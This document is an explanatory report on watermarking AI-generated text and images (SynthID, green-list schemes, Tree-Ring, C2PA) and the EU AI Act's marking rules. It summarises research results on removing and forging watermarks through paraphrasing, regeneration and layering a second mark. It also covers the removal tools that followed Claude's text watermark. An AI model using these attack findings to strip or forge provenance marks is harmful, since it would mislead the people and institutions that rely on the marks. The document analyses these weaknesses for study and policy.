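| Synonyms | 92% | 89% | 98% | 99% |
| Swapped words | 42% | 43% | 93% | 98% |
| Typos | 32% | 22% | 93% | 96% |
| Marked passage makes up 25% of a longer text | 83% | 83% | 71% | 95% |
| Marked passage makes up 10% of a longer text | 4% | 0% | 86% | 86% |
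| Translation into French and back | 23% | 22% | 92% | 67% |
| Lighter paraphrase | 65% | 67% | 98% | 64% |
| Heavier paraphrase | 50% | 49% | 88% | 56% |

SynthID-Text handles synonyms well but typos and swapped words badly. One reason is that each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token can spoil five scores. If an editor changes a tenth of the tokens at random, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores stay intact. In the earlier one-round example, the expected z-score for 200 tokens of prose would fall from 3.5 to about 2.1, and the chance of detection from 89% to about 40%, or to about 12% if the editor changed a fifth of the tokens. With a fixed green list, changing a token spoils only its own score.

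Mixing watermarked text with unmarked text makes the watermark harder to detect. A marked passage of 200 tokens adds as much to the total score in a 2,000-token document as it would on its own, but the random variation is √10, or about 3.2, times as large, so a z-score of 3.5 falls to 1.1. The detector could check each passage separately, but every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

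Aaronson's method survived mixing much better than SynthID-Text. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger signal in each token, which noticeably reduced text quality.

Better paraphrasers remove watermarks more often. For each watermark, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 100 texts that the detectors had caught. After one rewrite, the detectors caught fewer than 30% for every watermark. ETH SRI Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, tested SynthID-Text on texts of about 1,000 tokens from Llama-2-7B at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An ordinary paraphrasing model removed the watermark while keeping the meaning in more than 90% of cases. Under the same conditions, it succeeded only 2% and 26% of the time against two versions of the green list. ETH SRI Lab also points out that Google DeepMind's own supplementary tests showed signs of the problem. After paraphrasing, a watermarked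 text of 1,000 tokens outscored an unmarked one only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some lower removal rates are misleading. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that, for SynthID-Text outputs from 100 prompts, substituting synonyms removed the watermark in 11% of cases and translation removed it in 2% to 3%. But the study counted a watermark as removed only if the score fell below 0.5, and unmarked texts averaged 0.501, so about half of all unmarked texts would count as watermarked.

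Their averages allow a rough correction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector with 1% false positives would need a threshold of about 0.522. After synonym replacement, the average score was 0.510, so the detector would miss about nine in ten texts. After translation, the averages were between 0.526 and 0.530, so it would still catch more than half. But synonym replacement visibly damaged the texts, raising grammatical errors per text from about 2 to 24. Ng and colleagues also tested a cryptographic watermark that anyone can check without a secret key, and every kind of edit removed it from every text.

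Other results exaggerate how easily watermarks can be removed. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested whether watermark evidence would meet the standards of US federal courts. Paraphrasing removed 98% of the SynthID-Text marks that their detector had found and 100% of the marks from two green-list methods. But the detectors had missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts before any editing. The SynthID-Text detector had found the mark in only 6 of 30 texts, so the 59 paraphrases behind the 98% figure came from at most six originals. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts. Their conclusion that these set-ups are unfit for court is well supported, but their removal rates are weak evidence of how a well-tuned detector would perform.

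The detection rate also depends on the model. Tamim and Khan note that, in Liang and colleagues' tests, the green list's detection rate under the same attack was 86% with one model and 33% with another. None of these figures come from the systems in use at Google or Anthropic. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains that Gemini gives outsiders only a yes-or-no answer, so researchers use the open-source version of SynthID-Text, which reports scores.

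### Better detectors and marks based on meaning

A provider can change how its detector weighs the evidence without changing the watermark. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) shows that the Bayesian detector is more robust than the plain average. It also proves that detection works best when g-values of 0 and 1 are equally likely, which is the usual setting. The paper describes its attack on the plain average as "black-box", meaning that the attack needs no view of the system's inner workings.

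One remedy is a weighted average that gives less weight to the later rounds (*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, 2025). Paraphrasing is still a problem, since ETH SRI Lab found removal rates above 90% when it used the weighted average. The Bayesian detector has a different drawback, as Dao and colleagues found that it raises false alarms on code.

Another approach is to tie the mark to the meaning of the text, which a paraphrase should preserve. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing, copying and pasting, and translating a text into another language and back all weakened SynthID-Text considerably. Their own system, SynGuard, combines SynthID-Text with SIR, a watermark based on meaning, and improved the F1 score by 11.1% on average across the attacks. F1 reflects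 both missed marks and false alarms, so this figure does not measure how many more marks survived.

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes another watermark of this kind. The watermark was the strongest of those tested after translation into German and French, though it too weakened as more words were edited. For paraphrased text, the ranking at 1% false positives depended on whether the researchers set the detection threshold using human writing or unmarked text from the same model. A different watermark came first in each case, so a small lead in such comparisons is weak evidence that one watermark is better.

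Watermarks that carry a message, such as a number identifying the user, are more fragile. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several with 32-bit messages. After an editor changed 10% of the words, detectors almost never recovered the whole message. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the text, they did little better than guessing each bit.

A provider could instead give every user a separate key, but Phan and colleagues warn that false alarms increase with the number of keys. If each of 100 keys has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, about 9.5% of unmarked texts will match at least one key.

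### Why forgery matters as much as removal

Removing a watermark makes a text look like most other text, and a missing watermark proves little anyway. Forging a watermark creates false evidence. A forger could make a student's own essay look machine-written, or publish a racist text that appears to come from Gemini. Once people know watermarks can be forged, someone caught by a genuine one can claim it was planted.

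ETH SRI Lab tested how well an outsider without the key could forge SynthID-Text by studying watermarked answers. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens and counted as successes only if GPT-4 rated the text as good and a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate flagged it as watermarked. Success rates were above 80% for two green-list watermarks but 4% for SynthID-Text. With three times as many watermarked answers to learn from, the rate for SynthID-Text rose to 15%. Switching to the Bayesian detector then lowered it to 5%, because that detector also learns what the real model's writing looks like, and the forger used a different model.

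Most of SynthID-Text's advantage came from its longer context. Using four preceding tokens instead of three gives the forger many more combinations to learn, and this change alone cut the forging success rate to 15%. The tournament lowered it to 9%, and skipping the watermark when a context repeats lowered it to 4%.

The longer context also makes the mark easier to remove, since each edit spoils more scores. ETH SRI Lab attributes most of SynthID-Text's weakness against paraphrasing to the longer context. The fixed green list held up best against paraphrasing in Liang and colleagues' tests, but it is easier to forge because a forger has only one list to learn. Pang (2024) likewise reports in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* that common design choices leave watermarks open to removal or forgery. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) treats this trade-off as fundamental.

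Robustness to small edits also permits a cruder kind of forgery, because someone can change the meaning of marked text without removing the mark. Suppose a marked answer about a medicine includes the warning "do not take this with alcohol" and someone deletes the word "not". The detector will still find the mark, since most of the words came from the model, and the provider will seem to have given dangerous advice.

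Forgeries made by learning from a model's answers may also be detectable. ETH SRI Lab examined 2,000 attempted forgeries of SynthID-Text and found statistical traces that, given enough text, distinguish them from genuinely marked text. It left open whether forgers could learn to avoid these traces, and whether the traces would appear if someone trained a new model on marked answers. Its experiments date from December 2024 and used an attack that nobody had adapted to SynthID-Text, so a more determined forger might well exceed 15%.

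### The removal tools of August 2026

Within days of Anthropic starting to watermark Claude's text in August 2026, developers released tools that they said would remove the mark. US searches for such tools rose 60% in a week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*). One free project collected more than 14,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developer said he supported labelling AI content but objected to a mark that doesn't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it helped to edit.

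Nobody had shown that the removal tools worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported that many of them only strip metadata or hidden characters. This leaves Claude's text watermark intact because the watermark is in the choice of words. Removing it takes substantial rewriting, which Stanciuc, the developer of the most popular tool, at first admitted was not yet working. Stanciuc later described a version that rewrites the text, but without any guarantee that the watermark is gone.

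Research on paraphrasing suggests that thorough rewriting would often remove the watermark, though none of those experiments used Claude. Users of removal tools could not tell whether the tools worked, because Anthropic had not released a public detector. Keeping the detector private makes it harder for attackers to check their progress, but it also lets sellers advertise tools that do nothing to the watermark.

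## Image watermarks from Google and OpenAI under test

Google and OpenAI both mark their AI-generated pictures with SynthID. This image watermark works differently from the text watermark of the same name in Gemini, and it survives everyday editing much better than text watermarks do. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand, and researchers have removed or forged most of the other image watermarks they have tried. There is little public evidence about attacks on SynthID.

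### Why pictures can hold more than text

A text watermark can influence at most 200 word choices in a 200-token passage, and the model has little freedom in many of them. A 512 × 512 pixel image contains 786,432 colour values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and most of them can change slightly without anyone noticing.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system and tests SynthID-O, a version available to other companies through partnerships. SynthID-O hides a 136-bit message in a picture of that size, which leaves more than 5,700 colour values per bit. The encoder can spread each bit widely, so the message can survive the loss of part of the picture.

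After random everyday edits, the decoder read 99.6% of the bits correctly, but even one wrong bit can make an identifier wrong. If the errors were spread evenly across all pictures, about 57% of the messages would be read without error, so an operator has to use some of the bits for error correction. SynthID separately detects whether a picture has a watermark, which takes much less information than reading the whole message.

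Some images have little room for a hidden signal. Gowal and colleagues list logos with a few flat colours, pixel art, sparse drawings and slow gradients among the difficult cases. They suggest that a provider could leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

### A mark added to the finished picture

SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with tiny changes, and the decoder judges whether a picture contains such changes. Gowal and colleagues write the training goal as follows:

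minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit, such as a crop or compression. The penalty ℓ applies when the decoder fails to detect the watermark in an edited picture or detects one in an unmarked picture. The limit ε caps the visible difference, d, between the original and the watermarked copy. A higher limit allows a stronger watermark, but people are more likely to see it.

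Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with all its current and future generators without needing a separate detector for each. The hidden message can distinguish between customers who share the system. But the encoder slightly changes every picture it marks. To check whether the change was visible, Google's developers looked at pairs of pictures and tried to pick the marked one, aiming for a success rate within ten points of the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger study with outside raters, SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any of seven rival watermarks.

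### A mark planted in the starting noise

A provider can also hide a pattern in the noise from which a diffusion model starts a picture. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, explain the best-known method, Tree-Ring. Tree-Ring treats the noise as a sum of waves of different widths and directions, and writes a ring-shaped pattern into their strengths. The model then removes the noise as usual.

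The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then measures how far it lies from the secret pattern:

distance = (1/|M|) Σ |Wᵢ − F(z)ᵢ|.

W is the pattern, F(z) is the estimated noise described as waves, and the sum covers the |M| positions where the pattern should be. An unmarked picture would match the pattern only by chance, so a small distance suggests a watermark.

This approach needs no extra change to the finished picture, and some versions provably preserve its quality. But it works with only one type of generator, and Gowal and colleagues warn that it can make a model's pictures less varied. Detection also takes a lot of computing because it requires running the generator backwards. Slow detection would be a serious problem for Google, which expects to run detection orders of magnitude more often than marking, for example to check pictures across social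 media and web search.

Generators that build a picture token by token can use a version of the green list from text watermarking, favouring some visual tokens over others. OpenAI's GPT-4o generator builds pictures token by token, but OpenAI can still use SynthID because SynthID's encoder doesn't depend on how the generator works.

### Deployment at Google and OpenAI

Gowal and colleagues reported that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In spring 2026 Google announced that people had used its tools to make more than 100 billion images and videos (Ars Technica, *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*, 2026). By October it was reporting more than 180 billion marked items (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). These are Google's own counts and they don't all use the same unit, but the growth is clearly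 large. They cover the marks Google and its partners have added and don't measure how many a detector could still find after people have edited and shared the files.

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata, to DALL-E 3 images in 2024 and adopted the SynthID watermark in May 2026. Images from ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API now carry both, according to *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026). The metadata can hold more information, while the watermark can survive a screenshot that strips the metadata. OpenAI acknowledges that watermarks can also degrade. The company extended SynthID to audio in July 2026 and gave developers automated access to its checking tool, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*.

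Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on October 7, 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Anyone can therefore check an image for a watermark, but Anthropic and OpenAI still restrict their text detectors to approved users.

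A positive result means someone created or edited the file with AI. A photographer who removes a lamppost from a real photo with an AI tool may get the same result as someone who generates the whole scene. The detector can help distinguish these cases by showing which regions of a partly edited image carry the mark, as Voss (2026) reports in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*.

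### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday edits, including rotations, crops, compression, filters and added text. They set each detector to average 0.1% false positives under the harshest edits. The table shows the share of watermarked photographs that SynthID-O and the best rival in each row detected.

| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest strength | Best rival, harshest strength |
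|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Lower image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Rotation, cropping and other spatial changes | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.1% | 56% |
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 99.7% | 83% |

The competing watermarks mostly fail when an edit moves the picture's contents around. StegaStamp, for example, survived reductions in image quality perfectly but fell to about 15% under the harshest spatial changes. It also left the most visible flaws of all the watermarks in the study.

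These results are very strong, but Google built SynthID, trained it to withstand common edits, and chose the edits for the test. It also tested the partner version rather than the one in its own products. The study did not have a separate category for screenshots. A screenshot usually resizes and recompresses a picture, and often crops it, so the row for combined edits is probably the best guide.

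In July 2026, a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms during speculation about his health. The SynthID mark was still detectable after people had taken screenshots of the image and reposted them, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This supports the claim about screenshots, but one success is weak evidence of the overall detection rate, because a fake that had lost its mark would not make the news as a SynthID failure.

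Google's services handle more than a million SynthID checks a day, according to Voss. If most of the pictures were unmarked, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. The operator can let the detector abstain on unclear cases, as with SynthID-Text.

### Regeneration by another model

An image model can rebuild an existing picture so that it looks much the same but has new fine detail. The watermark may disappear with the old detail. People can do this to remove a watermark on purpose, but using AI to sharpen or restyle a picture can also remove it unintentionally.

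In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) tested four watermarks for generators that build pictures piece by piece. With detectors set to a 1% false positive rate, two existing regeneration tools removed the IndexMark and WMAR watermarks from 48% to 74% of pictures. A stronger tool left the watermark detectable in only 3% of IndexMark pictures, but noticeably damaged the pictures. ClusterMark was harder to remove with these tools.

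The researchers then designed a regeneration attack for this type of watermark. The attack needed neither the original generator nor the secret key, and afterwards the typical picture from each of the three schemes no longer triggered the detector. The fourth scheme, BitMark, survived each regeneration attack in at least 99% of cases. Müller and colleagues suggest that BitMark is harder to remove because it influences many more choices in each picture.

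Whether a watermark survives depends on the removal tool as well as the watermark. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested a cryptographic image watermark and found that one regeneration tool removed it from 2 of 186 pictures and another from 334 of 500.

Google trained SynthID to resist regeneration models that Gowal and colleagues call "weak". SynthID's 99.98% detection rate covers only the 30 everyday edits, so it doesn't show how well the watermark would survive a stronger regeneration model.

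### Deliberate removal

Gowal and colleagues classify attackers by their goals and their access. An attacker may want to remove a watermark, forge one, change the hidden message, or steal the keys or the watermarking networks. "Black-box" attackers can only use the public service, while "white-box" attackers have full access to the networks. An attack is also much easier for someone who has both the original and marked versions of an image.

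The paper says that perfect security is impossible, in line with the theorem about strong watermarks described earlier. Google aims to make black-box attacks too expensive to run at scale, so it has a reason to keep the networks private and limit how often outsiders can query the detector. The public site bars bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The automated access OpenAI offers to its checking tool could help attackers test many altered copies unless the company limits its use.

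Watermarks that start from patterned noise have done badly against deliberate attacks. Zhu and colleagues report that after one removal attack, the AUC fell below 0.1 for all four relatives of Tree-Ring in their results. The AUC here is the chance that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and one that does no better than chance has 0.5.

An AUC that low means the attack made the altered pictures look less like marked pictures than ordinary pictures do, so an unusually low score is suspicious in itself. The detector for Zhu and colleagues' own watermark therefore flags scores that are too low as well as too high. Their system also varies the position and timing of the pattern according to the picture's content. It had the best results across three removal attacks and three forgery attacks. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker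 did not know how the system works, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

Adding a second watermark can also erase the first. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, tested eight schemes, including Tree-Ring but not SynthID, by applying another mark on top of each. With the most effective choice of second mark, detection fell to nearly zero for five of the eight. The strongest of these attacks caused less than half as much visible damage as the strongest regeneration attacks. No second mark pushed the detection rate below 50% for RoSteALS or ZoDiac.

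An attacker would need to know which watermark a picture carries. Bulychev and colleagues trained a program that identified the scheme from the picture alone with 88% to 95% accuracy. When they used its answers to choose the second mark, the share of message bits that the original decoder read correctly fell by 25% to 48%. Guessing gets half the bits right, so a drop of 48% from a perfect score leaves almost nothing of the message.

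The second mark usually remains readable, so the attacker can claim the picture or at least dispute its origin. Petrov and colleagues had earlier found that many watermarks can coexist in one picture, but they studied combinations meant to work together, while Bulychev and colleagues looked for the most destructive ones. The conflict could also arise by accident if someone edits one company's AI picture with another company's tool and both add a mark.

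### Forged marks on real photographs

Forging a watermark could make a genuine news photo look AI-generated. Zhu and colleagues report that, for watermarks related to Tree-Ring, a forger with a single marked picture could make unmarked pictures pass as marked, with an AUC of nearly 1. Forgery mostly failed against the three token-based schemes that Müller and colleagues tested, unless the forger had the exact encoder that the detector used.

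BitMark was hard to remove but easy to forge. One attack, which needed no access to the generator, put a detectable mark on 59% of real photographs on average, and on 88% with the best tool the researchers tried. Another attack succeeded between 72% and 91% of the time, with more visible distortion at the higher rates. The researchers had to query the detector to tune this attack, which is another reason for a public detection service to limit queries.

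A stricter threshold would block many of the forgeries but would defeat BitMark's purpose, which is to help AI companies keep synthetic pictures out of their training data. A model trained on marked pictures can reproduce a faint trace of the mark in its own output, and a detector needs a low threshold to catch that trace. Müller and colleagues found no threshold that would catch the faint traces and also reject the forgeries. They point out that photographers could exploit this by forging the mark on their own photos to keep them out of AI training data.

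To make forgery harder, Google trains the encoder to fit each watermark to its picture, so that a mark copied onto another picture is less likely to work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest combining the watermark with fingerprinting. A picture would count as Google's only if it carried the right hidden message and also matched a stored fingerprint. That would stop a forger who had only copied the mark. But storage costs money and false matches become more common as the database grows, so Google would have to delete old fingerprints, and the genuine pictures they belonged to would then fail the test.

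### The April 2026 claim about SynthID

In April 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark without inside access. The Verge's article on the claim, reproduced in techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, shows a picture before and after the developer weakened the mark enough to fool detectors. The two versions differ only slightly.

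Google disputed the claim. "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks," spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge, as quoted in AIChief's *Google's AI watermark system cracked*. Her statement does not rule out that the tool works on some images. AIChief had not verified the project but saw no sign that a novice could use it to remove or insert marks at will. Aloshdenny also said, more modestly, that SynthID is meant to make misuse too much trouble for most people, not to be unbreakable. In July, Ars Technica similarly described the watermark as hard to break but not a solution to misinformation.

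Google can update its decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks on pictures already in circulation. If someone learned to recognise or copy the current mark, billions of existing pictures would remain exposed even after Google changed the encoder. Gowal and colleagues therefore give more weight to weaknesses that only a change to the encoder can fix.

### Traces that removal leaves behind

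Removing a watermark can leave traces that a detector can find. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate forensic detector for each of six removal methods, using clean pictures and pictures processed by that method. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures.

The researchers then gave five of the removers 150 watermarked pictures each and checked whether each result had lost its watermark, still looked close enough to the original, and escaped the forensic detector. Only one of the 750 results passed all three tests, and it came from the random walk that Zhang and colleagues used in their impossibility proof. Another remover erased every watermark and kept every picture close to the original, but the forensic detector caught all 150.

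The detectors' results barely changed after the researchers converted every picture to the same uncompressed format, so the detectors were not just responding to file formats. Light, harmless processing with generative models caused false alarms in 0.4% to 4% of cases, depending on the detector.

Compression is a bigger problem. For the remover the researchers studied most closely, saving the pictures as JPEGs at quality 75 cut the detection rate to 74.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. At a stricter 0.1% false-positive rate, saving at quality 85 cut detection from 98% to 28%. Social media platforms often recompress uploads, so the traces may be hard to find where they would be most useful. Goonatilake and Ateniese suggest training detectors on compressed pictures but have not tested this.

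The detectors had also been trained on examples from the remover they were meant to detect, so they might miss a new one. The researchers proved that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could leave no trace.

If the forensic detector flags a picture, the picture has probably been through a watermark remover, but it was not necessarily made by AI. The training examples included pictures that had never carried a watermark, so the detector should also flag a real photo that someone has put through the same tool. Someone could do this on purpose to discredit a genuine photo.

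### What a missing mark means

SynthID's public detector can find marks only from companies that use SynthID. Voss notes that this excludes most output from open-source generators. OpenAI's checking tool covers even less, because it finds a signal only if OpenAI's own tools processed the file and the signal has survived.

Open-weight image generators, which anyone can download and run, have the same weakness as open text models. A user can usually skip the marking step or replace patterned starting noise with ordinary noise. A mark trained into the generator, such as Stable Signature, is harder to switch off, but in tests by Bulychev and colleagues, adding a second watermark almost completely erased Stable Signature and four other marks.

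How much a clean result should reassure someone depends mainly on what share of AI pictures carry a watermark. Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and that the detector finds 99% of marks with no false alarms. If 60% of the AI pictures come from companies that use SynthID, the detector flags 297 of them. Of the 703 pictures it does not flag, 203 are still AI-made, or 29%. If only 20% come from those companies, the share is 45%, only slightly below the 50% before the check. A perfect detector would lower that 45% by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

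Deliberate fakes are probably less likely than AI images in general to carry a watermark, because someone who plans to deceive people can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

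## The EU marking rules and whether outsiders can check compliance

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required almost every company that offers generative AI in Europe to mark its output. When a detector finds no mark, that is stronger evidence that content wasn't AI-generated if more companies mark their output. The law doesn't specify how to do it, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Regulators can demand evidence that a company complies, but outsiders can check very little, especially for text.

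### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take costs into account. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the exemptions. One covers systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, so a spelling checker need not mark its corrections. Another covers uses authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime.

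Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when content is a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Standard newsroom review meets that condition, according to AI News. Satire, fiction and other creative works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

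In the hiring example, the provider has to mark the applicant summaries, but Article 50(4) doesn't require the employer to label them, because they are neither deepfakes nor published text.

The deployers' duties took effect on August 2, 2026, as did the marking duty for systems that reached the EU market on or after that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of older systems until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that this extension does not cover deployers. Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2.

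A provider that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for those just above that size, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Commission's AI Office enforces it for the systems it supervises. The office has also opened channels for reporting suspected breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. No authority appeared to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. The lack of fines is weak evidence of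 compliance, since the deadline for older systems had passed only days before.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts, came out on June 10, 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so companies that sign it can use its measures to show compliance. The Code does not replace the law, according to Commission guidance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods satisfy Article 50. They may also have to compare those methods with the Code's measures and answer more requests for information, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

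The drafters acknowledge that, in most cases, "no single marking technique suffices to meet the four requirements" of the law. Anyone can easily read signed metadata, but it is also easy to lose. A watermark survives more handling but needs a special detector. The Code therefore requires both wherever the format allows.

| Content | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
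| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required, unless the text is very short |
| Plain text of 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required |
| Plain text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |

Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 English words. The drafters judged this the shortest text that current methods can mark with even basic reliability, and they expect the limit to fall. Many chat replies, product reviews and social media posts are shorter, so a provider can leave them unmarked and still follow the Code.

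Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is sufficient on its own. A provider that stores its outputs must protect them and give users control over what it keeps and for how long. The Code creates no general duty to store prompts. A log of outputs could show that a system produced a text without helping to explain why.

Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. The general public must be able to check any content it may see. The Code makes an exception for watermarks in plain text because their detectors are less reliable. Until better methods become standard, a provider may limit those detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their text detectors this way. For all types of content, the result must indicate whether it is based on metadata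 or a watermark. Users can ask for a signed copy of the result, which could be useful in a dispute.

The Code's quality requirements are broad, but they set no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Marks should survive ordinary processing, including screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Paraphrasing removed text watermarks in many of the experiments described earlier, so most text watermarks would fail a strict version of this test. But the requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their systems against their own benchmarks and can choose whether to involve independent experts. A market surveillance authority can ask for a provider's compliance documents and access to its detector, but the Code doesn't require the provider to publish its error rates.

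Signatories have a firm deadline of February 2, 2027, to make it easier to check content when nobody knows which company's system produced it. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries to the right detectors, add a public "signpost" to the content that names the detector to use, build a shared detector, or use a comparable method. A school could then check an essay for several companies' marks at once, although it might still need each company's permission to use a text detector.

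On November 18, 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Adobe, Amazon, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Article 50 still binds any of them that offer generative AI in the EU, and a company can mark its content without signing. Adobe, for example, helped found C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials.

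### How Content Credentials work, and how files lose them

The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description. When an image generator attaches C2PA's Content Credentials, it first writes statements about the file, such as which tool made it and that the tool used AI. It then computes a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if the picture data changes. Finally, it signs the statements and the hash with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

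A program that reads the credentials recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and the certificate against a list of trusted issuers. None of this requires a secret, so anyone can do it. A valid result shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer's statements are true.

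The signature is only as trustworthy as the signer's control of the private key. If a model runs on a user's own computer, the key may have to be there too, and the user could extract it and sign anything. The Code therefore relaxes its key-security rule where secure handling isn't possible.

Content Credentials can disappear without any attempt to deceive. A screenshot is a new file with no credentials. Websites that resize or recompress uploads often discard the metadata, and messaging apps may too. The resulting file looks just like one that never had credentials.

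The Code does little to stop platforms from discarding metadata, since it only encourages signatories that run social platforms or search engines to keep the metadata on content they distribute. Signatories do have to preserve existing credentials, where feasible, when someone feeds a marked file into their AI system. They must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata or, for open-source systems, at least advise against it in the documentation.

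Even when a provider attaches good credentials and they reach a platform, users may never see them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description. The test used one video and took place nine months before the EU rules applied, so it is weak evidence of how the platforms behave now.

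Using two kinds of mark can also produce contradictory results. Suppose someone edits an AI picture in a program that writes new credentials without mentioning AI. The new credentials may have a valid signature and suggest human work, while a detector may still find the old AI watermark in the pixels. The Code requires a detector to identify the kind of mark it found, but not to resolve such a conflict.

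### What outsiders can test

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many argued that the mark would spoil Claude's code, identify its users, or both. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) collected these claims and the companies' assurances, and asked what evidence would settle each one. They sorted both into claims that anyone can test, claims that can be tested only with the vendor's cooperation, and claims that nobody can verify until new institutions exist.

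Many claims fall into more than one group because evidence about the published method, SynthID-Text, doesn't settle questions about the version a company runs. The table lists the main disputes.

| Disputed claim | What anyone can test now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The mark adds hidden characters or extra tokens | Claude itself, whose text has so far matched Anthropic's denial | Nothing |
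| The mark makes answers worse | The published method on open models | Claude's answers with and without the mark |
| The mark is easy, or impossible, to remove | The published method on open models | A company detector that reports scores |
| The detector wrongly accuses people | Very little | The company's settings and error rates |
| Detection works unevenly across languages and groups | The published method on open models | Results from the deployed system for each language and group |
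| The mark identifies the user | Nothing decisive | An independent audit of the secret keys |

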